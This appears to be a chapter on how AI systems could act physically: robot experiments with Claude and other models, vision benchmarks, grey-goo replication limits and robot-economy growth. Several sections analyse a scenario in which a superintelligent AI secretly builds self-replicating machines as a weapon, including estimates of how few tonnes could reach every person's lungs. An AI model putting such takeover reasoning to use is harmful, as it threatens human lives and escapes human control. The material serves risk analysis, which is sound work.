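Robots let an AI act on the world without asking a person to do each physical step. Anthropic had already put Claude in charge of a small shop in its office, where people did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment that used four-legged robots instead. Anthropic randomly split eight employees with little robotics experience into two teams of four. Each team tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, but only one team could use Claude.

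The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, Claude's team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team had not managed this by lunchtime, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Claude's team also told its robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off.

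Anthropic could not measure the size of the effect precisely with only two teams and a single day. Claude had also only been advising people. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports what happened when a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the programming by itself. The comparison covers four tasks, such as getting data from the robot's camera.

| Who did the programming | Time for the four tasks |
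|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

A researcher still plugged the laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, approved the commands and told Claude when to move on. Claude could move the robot behind the ball, but could not control the push well enough to bring the ball back. People could do this with a hand-held controller after some practice, by watching the ball drift and correcting for it. An Anthropic researcher who knew more about robots later wrote a program that did it automatically. In under a year, the programming had become almost twenty times faster, but Claude still could not do the step that depended on touching something and reacting to it.

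### Thinking while the teacup falls

General AI models have since become much better at handling objects. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple connected Claude Opus 5.5 to a robot arm and gave it twelve tasks, nine times each, with no training on any of them. They compared it with two models built for robots.

| Model | Successes out of 108 | Average time for a success |
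|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 104 | 280 seconds |
| FLUX 3 Action | 49 | 44 seconds |
| π0.5 | 30 | 62 seconds |

Nobody had told the general models how to grasp or push things, so they improvised. When a book lay too flat to pick up, a model slid it to the edge of the table and gripped the part that stuck out. When a large fruit was too wide for the gripper, a model pinned the fruit against something heavy, slid the gripper underneath and lifted.

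Apple's team supplied the arm, the gripper, three cameras and software for planning movements. The team also let Claude restart the arm after a collision, but ended a trial for the two specialised models if a collision stopped the arm, so the gap between Claude and those models is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. The specialised models were faster, but they succeeded mostly on the easier tasks. Even so, Claude was slow. It took 280 seconds on average and spent 211 of them reasoning while the arm stood still.

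An AI can stop to think while moving a cube on a table, but a walking robot will fall over if the AI controlling it takes too long. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes how the robotics company Galbot tested an earlier OpenAI model on both kinds of task. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials that mostly involved picking things up with one arm and putting them down. On a harder set of two-arm tasks, it succeeded in 13 of 50 trials, or 24 when it worked with a specialised model that made most of the movements. It struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand, and it never got a simulated walking robot to the end of an obstacle course in five attempts.

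Thirty seconds of simulated walking took 250 requests to GPT-6 Astra, at an average of 40 seconds each. The simulator paused while the model answered, for a total of about two and three-quarter hours. Bostrom imagined a mind so fast that a falling teacup would seem to take more than an hour to land. GPT-6 Astra is too slow to react to the fall at all, since a teacup drops a metre in about half a second. Engineers can partly avoid the problem by having a smaller program control fast movements while the large model makes the decisions, but someone has to build or train the smaller program first.

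The hardest tasks are still slow and expensive. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a demanding test with real robots. Each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground, which offers robot evaluations to companies, calculates that if progress continues for a year at the rate seen since September, the best model will complete nine in ten of these tasks, with each success taking three minutes and $12 of computing. But that rate is based on less than three months, and much of the gain came from two models that appeared eight days apart. At the slower pace of the previous two years, the best model would complete about a quarter of the tasks after a year.

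### Thirty strange homes

A factory can be arranged around its robots, but a robot acting for an AI elsewhere has to cope with places it has never seen. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, tested this in September 2026 by renting 30 homes near San Francisco, where its robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, as Salvador reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). A version that had not first learned from Figure's large collection of human behaviour did so in 9%. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported 237 successes in 420 trials and described the judging as blind in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

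According to 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology), in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot tidying a living room had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass, and a trial counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety. The homes, toys and towels were new to the robots, but they had trained on the same three chores in other places.

A success rate of 56% is impressive in an unfamiliar house but too low for a long unsupervised job. If each chore had that chance of success and the chores were independent, a robot would finish all three in a home only about 18% of the time. In simulated tests in *X2Real* (2026), four general robot models all did worse when conditions differed from those in training, and one model's success rate fell from 54% to 34%.

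For now, robot owners usually deal with this by collecting data on their own robots. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service in which customers upload such data and adapt the company's models to their own robots and tasks. An AI that used this service to control an unfamiliar robot would still need someone to run the robot and record what happened. Apple's results suggest that general models may need less of this help, at least for slow work on a table.

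### What more thinking does for eyesight

Many of the remaining errors are mistakes in visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, measured these with 544 short questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers kept a group only if at least three out of four people solved its original version.

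The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Individual people got about 91% of the original versions right, so the models were not worse than people overall. But the models were less consistent than those scores suggest. When Kelly and colleagues required four correct answers to every question in a group, they passed an average of 86% of the groups.

An AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models to errors in visual perception, and a second AI judge put the share at 72%. According to the first judge, the most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). The share was high partly because 58% of the questions included a picture, but visual errors were more common than that alone would explain. *HumanSightBench* (2026) consists entirely of visual questions that people can answer,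 and the best of eight models scored 65.6% even with three tries at each question.

Switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised the share of groups it passed from 55 to 98% in mathematics and symbol puzzles, but only from 67 to 70% in vision. A model can find a mistake in a sum by working through it again, but further reasoning won't easily help it find a mug it failed to notice.

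A robot has an advantage over a model looking at a single picture, because it can move and look again. In Apple's simulated tests, Claude Opus 5.5 needed about 35 rounds of looking and acting per task, and it succeeded in 83% of tasks. If it had had a 97% chance of reading the scene correctly in each round, and any mistake had made the task fail, it would have succeeded in only 34% (0.97³⁵).

Better reasoning also made up for worse sensors. When Apple's team withheld depth measurements and camera positions, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out much of the missing information by comparing views from different angles. Its success rate fell only from 83% to 76%, though it needed about 50% more rounds. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 fell from 52% to 11% under the same conditions. This is good evidence that intelligence can replace some equipment, as long as the AI can keep observing the effects of its actions.

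### Who would make the first assembler?

All these tests used existing laboratories and robots. No existing equipment can make molecular assemblers, so an AI would have to get people to develop equipment that could. It might not need to trick anyone. Companies such as CBN, whose microscope can place carbon atoms on silicon, would probably welcome an AI that designed better tools, and governments might pay for the work. But CBN's experiments need specialists who understand what they are building. An AI that worked with them openly could make real progress over years, and they would see each stage as it happened.

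Yudkowsky's plan avoids such people by starting with proteins, which many laboratories make to order for customers they have never met. That part of the fourth premise is believable, and GPT-5's work at Ginkgo makes it more so. Testing the products after they arrive would be harder. Ginkgo could tell GPT-5 how each mixture had performed because the protein glowed and the laboratory had an instrument to measure it. A helper with only a beaker could report only visible changes, such as the liquid turning cloudy. To find out whether a new molecular machine had the right shape and moved as intended, the AI would need much more specialised instruments, which mostly belong to institutions with trained staff.

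## How fast self-copying machines could spread

The fifth premise of the nanotechnology argument is that the machines multiply too fast for anyone to stop them. To test it, suppose that somebody has already built an assembler that can copy itself. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler imagined one floating in a bottle of chemicals and making a copy every thousand seconds. After ten hours, 36 doublings would have turned one machine into more than 68 billion. At that rate the machines would outweigh the Earth within two days, but the chemicals in the bottle would run out long before then. A replicator outdoors would have much more raw material. Whether the premise holds depends on when the replicator would run short of something it needs, and whether people could act before it had done terrible damage.

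### Drexler's warning and Joy's essay

Drexler's grey goo passage describes artificial plants with leaves as efficient as the solar cells of the time, which might crowd out real plants with foliage that nothing could eat. Tough artificial bacteria that could eat anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler added that the machines need not be grey or gooey, and that something able to wipe out life could still be less inspiring than crabgrass. He thought a simple laboratory accident could start their spread.

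Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much wider audience by reprinting the passage in Wired magazine. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots share a danger that bombs lack, because they can copy themselves. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, but Joy feared that small groups might one day cause as much destruction with knowledge alone.

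Drexler had proposed a shield of defensive nanomachines that would act like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that nothing could prevent the shield from attacking the biosphere, as an overactive immune system attacks the body. He thought the only realistic choice was relinquishment, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies. One of his examples, the treaty banning biological weapons, is a mixed precedent because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Joy also thought that assemblers would probably be developed within twenty years, but they had not been by 2020.

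### Two hours, if nothing got in the way

Joy gave no estimate of how fast grey goo could spread, but Robert Freitas produced one the same spring. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, used "ecophagy" for the eating of the environment and "biovorous" for machines that live on living things. He began by ignoring every limit except the supply of carbon:

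mass after time t = starting mass × e^(t ÷ τ)

Here τ is the time a machine takes to build its own mass. The formula uses e (about 2.72) instead of 2 because it assumes that each new part starts work as soon as it is built, before the whole copy is finished.

1. The first machine has 70 million atoms and weighs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg.
2. It copies itself in 100 seconds, which leaves some slack if each of its two arms places a million atoms a second.
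3. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, and 23% of that is carbon. If the machines are mostly carbon, there is enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of them.
4. The mass therefore has to grow by a factor of about 7 × 10³², which is e⁷⁶. At 100 seconds for each factor of e, this takes 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

If each machine had to be complete before it could start copying, the job would take 109 doublings, or three hours.

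The same arithmetic gives an absurd result for bacteria, the fastest of which double every 15 to 20 minutes. If a single bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram kept doubling every 20 minutes, its descendants would outweigh all life on Earth after 34 hours. Bacteria have existed for billions of years without this happening. According to Freitas and Merkle, exponential growth depends on plenty of materials and energy, somewhere for the waste to go, room to spread and a low enough death rate. Growth slows or stops when any of these conditions fails.

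### Wind, crowding and sulphur

However fast the machines copy themselves, they also have to travel to new material. Freitas assumed that wind would carry them at a typical speed of 10 metres a second, and estimated the minimum time to cover the globe as √(Earth's surface area ÷ number of release sites) ÷ wind speed. For one site this comes to 26 days, which he rounded to 30. Ten thousand evenly spaced sites would cut it to about six hours, and a million to about 40 minutes.

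Freitas concluded that an attacker could easily get round this limit by using enough sites, which is true of an attacker with a fleet of aircraft. Yudkowsky's AI starts with a single beaker, so it would have to wait for the wind or first acquire much more physical capacity. The jet stream is several times faster than 10 metres a second, but it mostly blows from west to east, and air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres.

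Crowding also slows replication. A machine on a flat surface with neighbours on every side has nowhere to put a copy, so only the machines at the edge of a colony can keep multiplying. Freitas and Merkle point out that the total number of machines then grows with the square of time, far slower than exponential growth. Starting many separate colonies postpones the slowdown until the colonies meet.

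Some of the materials are scarce too. The published designs for nanomachine parts that Freitas looked at were 4 to 8% sulphur by weight, while the human body is about 0.2% sulphur. A machine at the top of that range would have to consume 41 times its own weight of living matter to get enough sulphur, so copying could take 41 times as long, or three and a half days instead of two hours. Freitas thought better designs could avoid most such shortages, and a designer who knew about the problem would presumably use less sulphur.

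### Why heat is the tightest limit

Drexler estimated that machines whose designers had not tried to save energy would give off about 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat for every kilogram they built. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by radiating it into space, and to radiate more it has to be hotter. At a steady temperature, the heat coming in equals the heat going out, which follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

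sunlight + heat from replicators = 4πR² × ε × σ × T⁴

R is the Earth's radius and T its surface temperature in kelvin. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε measures how well the surface radiates. Freitas set ε at 0.97, close to a perfect radiator. The right-hand side then comes to 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ watts, and the rest of his argument goes like this:

1. Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. With no replicators, T is 281 K, or 8°C. (The real average is about 15°C, because the model leaves out greenhouse gases and the sunlight that the Earth reflects.)
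2. At 300 K, or 27°C, the surface radiates 2.27 × 10¹⁷ watts. That leaves 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts for the replicators, more than two thousand times as much power as humanity uses.
3. A kilogram of replicators that builds another kilogram every 100 seconds gives off a megawatt. About 5 × 10¹⁰ kg of them would therefore use up the whole allowance. That is 0.001% of the biomass, or a tenth of a gram for each square metre of the Earth.
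4. From then on, total heat output has to stay level if the temperature is not to rise further. The machines can add only a fixed weight each day, so every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. About 17 doublings remain.
5. The last doubling takes 111 days. The earlier ones add up to nearly the same again, so the whole phase lasts about seven months.

The replicators would get through the first four-fifths or so of their doublings in under two hours and need seven months for the rest.

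The 111-day figure is 5 × 10²³ joules divided by 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts. That energy is 100 MJ for every kilogram of biomass on Earth, which is too high for two reasons. First, by Freitas's own figures, biomass holds only about 19 MJ per kilogram, so consuming all of it could not release that much heat. Second, the machines would weigh only 23% as much as the biomass they came from, and the last doubling builds only half of them. If they give off 100 MJ for each kilogram of machine built in that doubling, the total is 5.8 × 10²² joules, so the last doubling takes 13 days and the whole phase takes less than four weeks.

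The answer also depends heavily on the replicators' efficiency and on how hot the Earth is allowed to become. The table uses Freitas's formula and his energy assumption.

| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 580 days | 58 days | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | 111 days | 11 days | 2.7 hours |
| 320 K (47°C) | 49 days | 4.9 days | 1.2 hours |
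| 373 K (100°C) | 16 days | 1.6 days | 23 minutes |

The programmer Hal Finney thought that 100 MJ/kg was far too generous to the defenders, because anyone designing a stealthy replicator would try to save energy (Finney 2000, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a post to a mailing list). Green plants use 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and Drexler thought that 0.1 MJ/kg might be possible in theory. At 10 MJ/kg, Freitas's seven months shrink to about three weeks, or to two and a half days if the machines also give off heat only for what they build.

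Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, replied the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Bradbury, 2000). He argued that efficient machines would be slow, because moving molecules quickly gives off heat, and said he knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and fast. This is a sensible general rule, since friction usually rises with speed, but it is not enough to work out where between 0.1 and 100 MJ/kg a good design would fall.

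Growth may also be slower than the table implies. The formula spreads the heat evenly over the planet, but a kilogram of replicators working at full speed would give off as much heat as 330 kettles boiling in the same spot, beside the plants it was consuming. The machines might set fire to their food long before the average temperature had changed. Freitas's results are therefore reliable only as orders of magnitude. They make it very implausible that replicators could consume the whole biosphere in two hours, but they are too rough to settle whether it would take a few days or a few years.

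### Dust that lives on sunlight

Freitas also considered replicators that float in the air, run on sunlight and take their carbon from carbon dioxide. They closely resemble the "diamondoid bacteria" of *AGI Ruin*, and Freitas thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for comments on his draft. The machines would have to be made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, because the air contains very little of anything else. Freitas called this very difficult but possible in theory.

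A replicator would have to survive ultraviolet light long enough to reproduce, which would set a minimum size. Freitas estimated that one with a graphite sunshade would be about 550 nanometres wide. It would weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ kg, so at 100 MJ/kg it would need 17 billionths of a joule to make a copy. If half its surface collected sunlight of 100 to 400 watts per square metre at 10% efficiency, gathering that energy would take between one and four hours.

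Freitas rounded this down to 46 minutes. He then calculated that a swarm starting from one machine would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after 2.0 days, leaving 3.5 hours between the first clear sign and darkness. If each cycle took one to four hours, the sky would go dark in roughly 3 to 11 days, or longer once the nights are included. Neither calculation includes the time the wind would need to spread the machines.

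Once the machines shade one another, they can no longer grow exponentially, because they are already catching nearly all the available light. This limit comes too late to protect crops, which need the same light. Freitas estimated that the machines would need another 72 days to use up the carbon dioxide in the air.

### Would a warning be enough?

Freitas concluded that people could detect every kind of ecophagy early enough to stop it, as long as they were watching. In his best-known scenario, replicators stay hidden by working slowly enough to warm the Earth by only 4°C, and so take 20 months. That figure covers only the last doubling, and by the rule he used for the seven months, the whole phase would take more than three years. Finney called this scenario absurd because people would notice that New York was gone even if the temperature had barely changed.

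He had a more serious objection to the step from detection to defence. Against airborne replicators, Freitas proposed 88,000 tonnes of defensive nanorobots that could not copy themselves. Aircraft would release them from a million sites, and they would sweep the atmosphere with nets of very fine mesh. One sweep takes 24 hours. Even if detectors improved enough to find the swarm at a hundred-millionth of its full size, they would give only about 14 hours' warning before the sky went dark, at the copying speed Freitas assumed. The defenders would have to finish the sweep in the dark, which might be possible because the swarm would no longer be growing exponentially.

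To protect everything else, Freitas imagined 10²¹ monitoring robots that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney pointed out that this would be among the most sophisticated imaginable uses of nanotechnology, while the attacking machines in Freitas's scenario were less efficient than grass. Finney argued that grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" by the time anybody had built such a system.

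Bradbury replied that defence could begin with existing satellites and gas sensors and become more sophisticated as the threat did. He also thought that defenders had an advantage, because wrecking a nanobot with a neutron beam takes far less energy than building the nanobot. But the beam also harms whatever the nanobot is sitting on, and nobody has stockpiled such weapons. Finney was right that the paper showed much more about noticing grey goo than about stopping it. His criticism is even stronger if the attacker is a superintelligence, because Freitas's defence assumes that both sides have equally good technology.

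### Five tonnes would be enough

All these limits apply to converting the whole biosphere. An attacker who only wanted to kill people would need far fewer machines. The hourly-doubling replicators that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would only have to reach people's lungs. A machine a micron across would weigh about a trillionth of a gram. Less than five tonnes of them would be enough to put one in every cubic metre of the atmosphere, and an adult breathes roughly ten cubic metres a day.

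One machine could become five tonnes in 62 doublings, or about two and a half days at one doubling an hour. The main delay would be waiting for the wind to spread the machines. Even at 100 MJ/kg, the swarm would give off only about 130 megawatts of heat, less than many power stations, and Freitas's heat limit would not matter until the swarm reached 50 million tonnes. Nobody would notice the difference in the air, because even quiet country air already contains millions of dust particles per cubic metre.

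One machine could not carry enough poison to kill anybody, though. Even for botulinum toxin, a lethal dose weighs something like 100,000 times as much as the machine. Each machine would first have to double about 17 times inside the body, or build up the toxin in some other way. Because there is no sunlight there, it would need a second source of energy, and it would also need a way to avoid the immune system. This makes the design harder, but a designer who could already build a free-living solar replicator might well manage it.

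Freitas recognised that a malicious designer would probably let the machines multiply quietly and then have them all stop copying and attack. He calculated that 42 grams of nanorobots could kill a person in a second but that one milligram would take about 60 years. This result is more reassuring than it should be, because it assumes that the machines kill by drilling through tissue and does not apply to machines that release a toxin.

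### Why bacteria have not eaten the world

Microbes already do most of what grey goo is supposed to do. They live in soil, seawater and rock, they eat many different things, and some of them run on sunlight. Yet, as Bradbury noted, no single kind has taken over. Outside the laboratory, they are usually short of food or some element such as iron, while viruses kill them and larger organisms eat them. If three or four billion years of evolution have not produced an unstoppable omnivore, physics and chemistry may make one very hard to build.

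Living things sometimes sweep through a population that has no defence against them. A fungus from Asia killed several billion American chestnut trees in the first half of the twentieth century. It was much slower and more selective than grey goo would be, taking about forty years and attacking mainly one kind of tree. It spread because it was unfamiliar to its host, even though it was no more efficient than other fungi. Biologists have a similar worry about "mirror" bacteria, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems and natural enemies might fail to recognise.

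A replicator that eats everything would probably need some mechanical advantage over bacteria to outcompete them. Sceptics with a background in biochemistry have examined the proposed advantages one at a time.

| Proposed improvement on cells | Objection |
|---|---|
| Metal parts | Usable metal is scarce in most places, and tiny pieces corrode quickly |
| A dry interior, or a vacuum | Small parts stick together without a liquid, and a vacuum leaks whenever the machine takes something in |
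| A diamond body | Building it needs ingredients too reactive to survive near the rest of the machinery, and the machine can't easily take finished diamond apart to grow or divide |
| Rigid arms that place molecules | Extracting energy and making ingredients takes flexible catalysts such as enzymes, which shake too much at room temperature for precise placement |
| Working at high temperatures | The weak bonds that let enzymes change shape would break |

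On this view, a designer who solved each problem in turn would end up adding enzymes, water and something like a ribosome, and the machine would then be a cell with some useless extra parts.

Some of this goes too far. CBN's tools move carbon and silicon atoms by mechanical force, without enzymes, though they work in a vacuum at 77 K or colder, with a large microscope to check the result. A designer might also avoid several problems at once, for example by sending electrical or mechanical power into a sealed chamber so that no fuel molecules have to enter it. The table gives good reason to think that nobody has a workable design for a dry machine that could operate in a compost heap. It doesn't prove that no such design exists, and it gives little reason to doubt that a designer could succeed by modifying a living cell.

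### Accident and design

The laboratory accident in Drexler's original warning now looks very unlikely. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario an "obsolete distraction" and wished he had given it a less catchy name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe nanotechnology's benefits without its risks.

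Drexler had changed his mind about how people would use the technology. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, published that summer, he and Chris Phoenix argued that useful manufacturing needs no free-living replicators. A desktop factory full of fixed nanoscale tools would be simpler and more efficient, and it would not need to move about, live off natural materials or mutate. Drexler compared it to a printer with a fan and small rubber feet. A tool that fell out would stop working. Such factories could still make more factories, but only while someone supplied them with power and purified chemicals.

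In the Institute of Physics press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler accepted that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, and Phoenix said that one would have to be a deliberate product. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes a list of the five things it would need, drawn up by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix was director of research:

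- mobility, to travel through the environment
- a shell that keeps out ultraviolet light and stray chemicals
- control, meaning a full set of blueprints and a computer to read them
- metabolism, to break down whatever it finds into simple ingredients
- fabrication, to turn those ingredients into a copy

A factory needs only a version of the last one and some of the third, and nobody is likely to add the others by mistake. The Center therefore said that developing molecular manufacturing carries "absolutely no risk" of accidental grey goo, which is too strong because somebody might build a free-living replicator on purpose and then let it escape. The Center itself worried about irresponsible hobbyists, like the people who release computer viruses for fun.

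A hobbyist would not have to build a machine that eats everything to cause serious harm. Freitas thought the greatest near-term danger would come from simple replicators that eat one plentiful material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in roads. A machine that ate only tar would need a much simpler metabolism, and cars would carry it from town to town. It could do enormous damage without threatening most living things.

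Freitas and Drexler both wanted governments to ban free-living replicators and allow safe kinds of factory. Freitas opposed the broader relinquishment Joy had proposed, arguing that a ban on the whole field would mainly stop responsible groups, who would otherwise develop defences. By late 2003, Joy himself had said that these technologies would not stop on their own and that "the good guys" needed a head start.

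The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario is trying to build a weapon, so neither a targeted ban nor the lack of a commercial reason to build grey goo would deter it. It would still have to overcome the difficulty of combining all five abilities in one tiny machine. The machine would have to survive rain, frost, sunlight and microbes that might eat it, and laboratory tests would be a poor guide to whether it could. Unless the AI could predict from existing data how the machine would fare outdoors, it would need to release early versions there and collect measurements, and a microbiologist might find one before the weapon was ready.

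## How fast robots and factories could multiply

No ordinary robot can copy itself, but mines, power stations, chip plants and factories run by robots could together build more robots and more such facilities. This kind of industrial explosion wouldn't need molecular assemblers, but it would need robots and AI good enough to do the physical work that people do now. It would also be much harder to hide than nanotechnology made in a laboratory. The main uncertainty is how quickly such an economy could double in size.

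### From earpieces to robot factories

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimate how fast robots and factories could multiply. They expect three stages: AI-directed human labour, autonomous robot factories and nanotechnology.

AI-directed labour would come first because it needs no new machines. An AI could watch a job through a worker's camera and explain each step through an earpiece. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the best manual workers are perhaps two to six times as productive as average ones. If AI brought most workers up to that level, improved how firms operate and drew more people into manual work, they think physical output might rise about tenfold. That seems high, because instructions can't give anyone steadier hands, and a bricklayer who works three times as fast needs three times as many bricks. The gain could also happen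 only once, because the number of people is limited.

Robot factories would remove that limit. The world's stock of robots last doubled in about six years. Using a couple of rough methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it, robots could at first double in about a year. They mean this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, to distinguish a year from a month or a decade.

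Smaller machines could multiply faster still, since they have more surface for their weight and can take in materials more quickly. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect the process to end with nanotechnology, if the chemistry allows it. They estimate the top speed from animals with brains rather than bacteria, because bacteria may be too simple to build anything but copies of themselves.

| Stage | Estimated speed | Basis |
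|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | A single rise of about tenfold | The gap between average and top workers, better firms, more workers |
| Autonomous robot factories | Doubling in about a year at first | Rough calculations with present-day technology |
| Nanotechnology | Doubling in days or weeks at the fastest | Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks |

Davidson and Hadshar expect this physical growth to start later than the intelligence explosion, because AI will probably automate thinking before physical work. Current models plan much better than they handle objects. Physical growth should also be slower. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double. The feedback loop also has a longer delay,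 because a better robot, unlike a better program, has to be physically built.

### Wright's law

Robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law, which generalises this finding, is that a product's cost falls by a fixed share each time the total number made doubles.

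cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − share saved per doubling)ⁿ

Solar panels have followed Wright's law for decades, getting about 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd applies the same 20% rate to humanoid robots that cost about $100,000 each, and notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%.

| Cumulative output multiplied by | Cost at 5% per doubling | At 20% | At 40% |
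|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (3 doublings) | $86,000 | $51,000 | $22,000 |
| 1,000 (10 doublings) | $60,000 | $11,000 | $600 |
| 100,000 (16.6 doublings) | $43,000 | $2,500 | $21 |

A walking robot for $21 would cost less than the metal in it, so the law must stop holding before the price falls that far. The $2,500 figure is more believable. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the same calculation in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for an industry that makes a billion robots a year. The world now makes about a tenth as many cars, but a car weighs roughly ten times as much as a robot, so the total weight would be similar.

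Growth also speeds up as robots take less effort to make. If the effort halves, the same factories can make twice as many robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the growth rate would double with every one to five doublings of the robot stock. If 10 million robots were doubling in number every year, their growth would have to become 52 times as fast for them to double every week.

| Doublings of the stock for each doubling of the growth rate | Time until robots double weekly | Robots by then |
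|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 years | 520 million |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 1.4 trillion |
| 5 | 7.1 years | 3.8 million billion |

If each robot used a kilowatt, 1.4 trillion of them would use about 70 times as much power as humanity does now. The robots in the bottom row would need more than twenty times as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the planet might fill up before robots could multiply that fast. Smaller and more efficient machines would postpone the problem, but a weekly doubling time is plausible only if robot makers learn quickly or AI finds much better designs without first building so many robots.

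### Fifteen doublings

About 3.5 billion people have jobs. A robot that never stopped would work 8,760 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. Roughly 800 million robots could therefore match the world's working hours.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If production had grown at that pace from the start, manufacturers would have built about 21,000 by the end of 2025, including those made in earlier years. Factories also have very roughly 5 million robot arms.

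| Starting stock | Doublings to reach 800 million | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,000 humanoids | 15.2 | 15 years | 15 months |
| 5 million robot arms | 7.3 | 7 years | 7 months |

The second row makes the arms look better than they are, since most of them stand in one place and repeat one task. Both rows also assume that nothing wears out. Suppose the number of robots would double every year if they never broke. If they wore out at a rate of a fifth of the stock each year, the number would double every 17 months. If they lasted only a year on average, it would shrink.

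Timothy Lee stresses this problem in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR. A robot is not worth buying if it goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn down. Six years earlier, Lee wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere, and they still haven't. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

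Lee's estimate still implies fast growth. Going from one robot to 100 million takes 26.6 doublings, so even at the slower end of his range, the number of robots would double every nine months. His doubts are mainly about when a good enough prototype will exist. Lee gives less than a 10% chance that AI systems could sustain themselves without people within 20 years, while Cotra thinks it more likely than not within 10.

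*Once robots can do physical jobs* suggests much faster growth, in which converted car factories might be making a billion robots a year in under five years. Starting from 10,000 a year, production would have to grow tenfold every year for five years. None of the wartime cases that Denain and Rivière collected grew nearly that fast. American production of synthetic rubber in the Second World War grew 4.65-fold a year and tank production 4.47-fold. At the rubber industry's pace, the same increase would take seven and a half years. A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* guessed that it would take about a year with superintelligent help.

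Denain and Rivière are more cautious. In their scenario, robots become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create almost unlimited demand. They think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The main constraint is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable planetary reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 a year. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they mostly set aside the effect of robots building robots, which is the basis of an industrial explosion.

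### An economy that copies itself

Another way to estimate the speed is to calculate how soon a robot could earn enough to buy a second one. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a $100,000 robot that works five times the hours of an employee who earns $50,000 a year. It does $250,000 worth of work a year and costs $25,000 a year to run, so it earns back its price in just over five months. This shows how eager investors would be to buy robots, but it is a poor guide to how fast robots could multiply, because the calculation values the robot's work at human wages, which would fall as robots became common. The factory that makes the second robot also needs steel, electricity and machine tools as well as labour.

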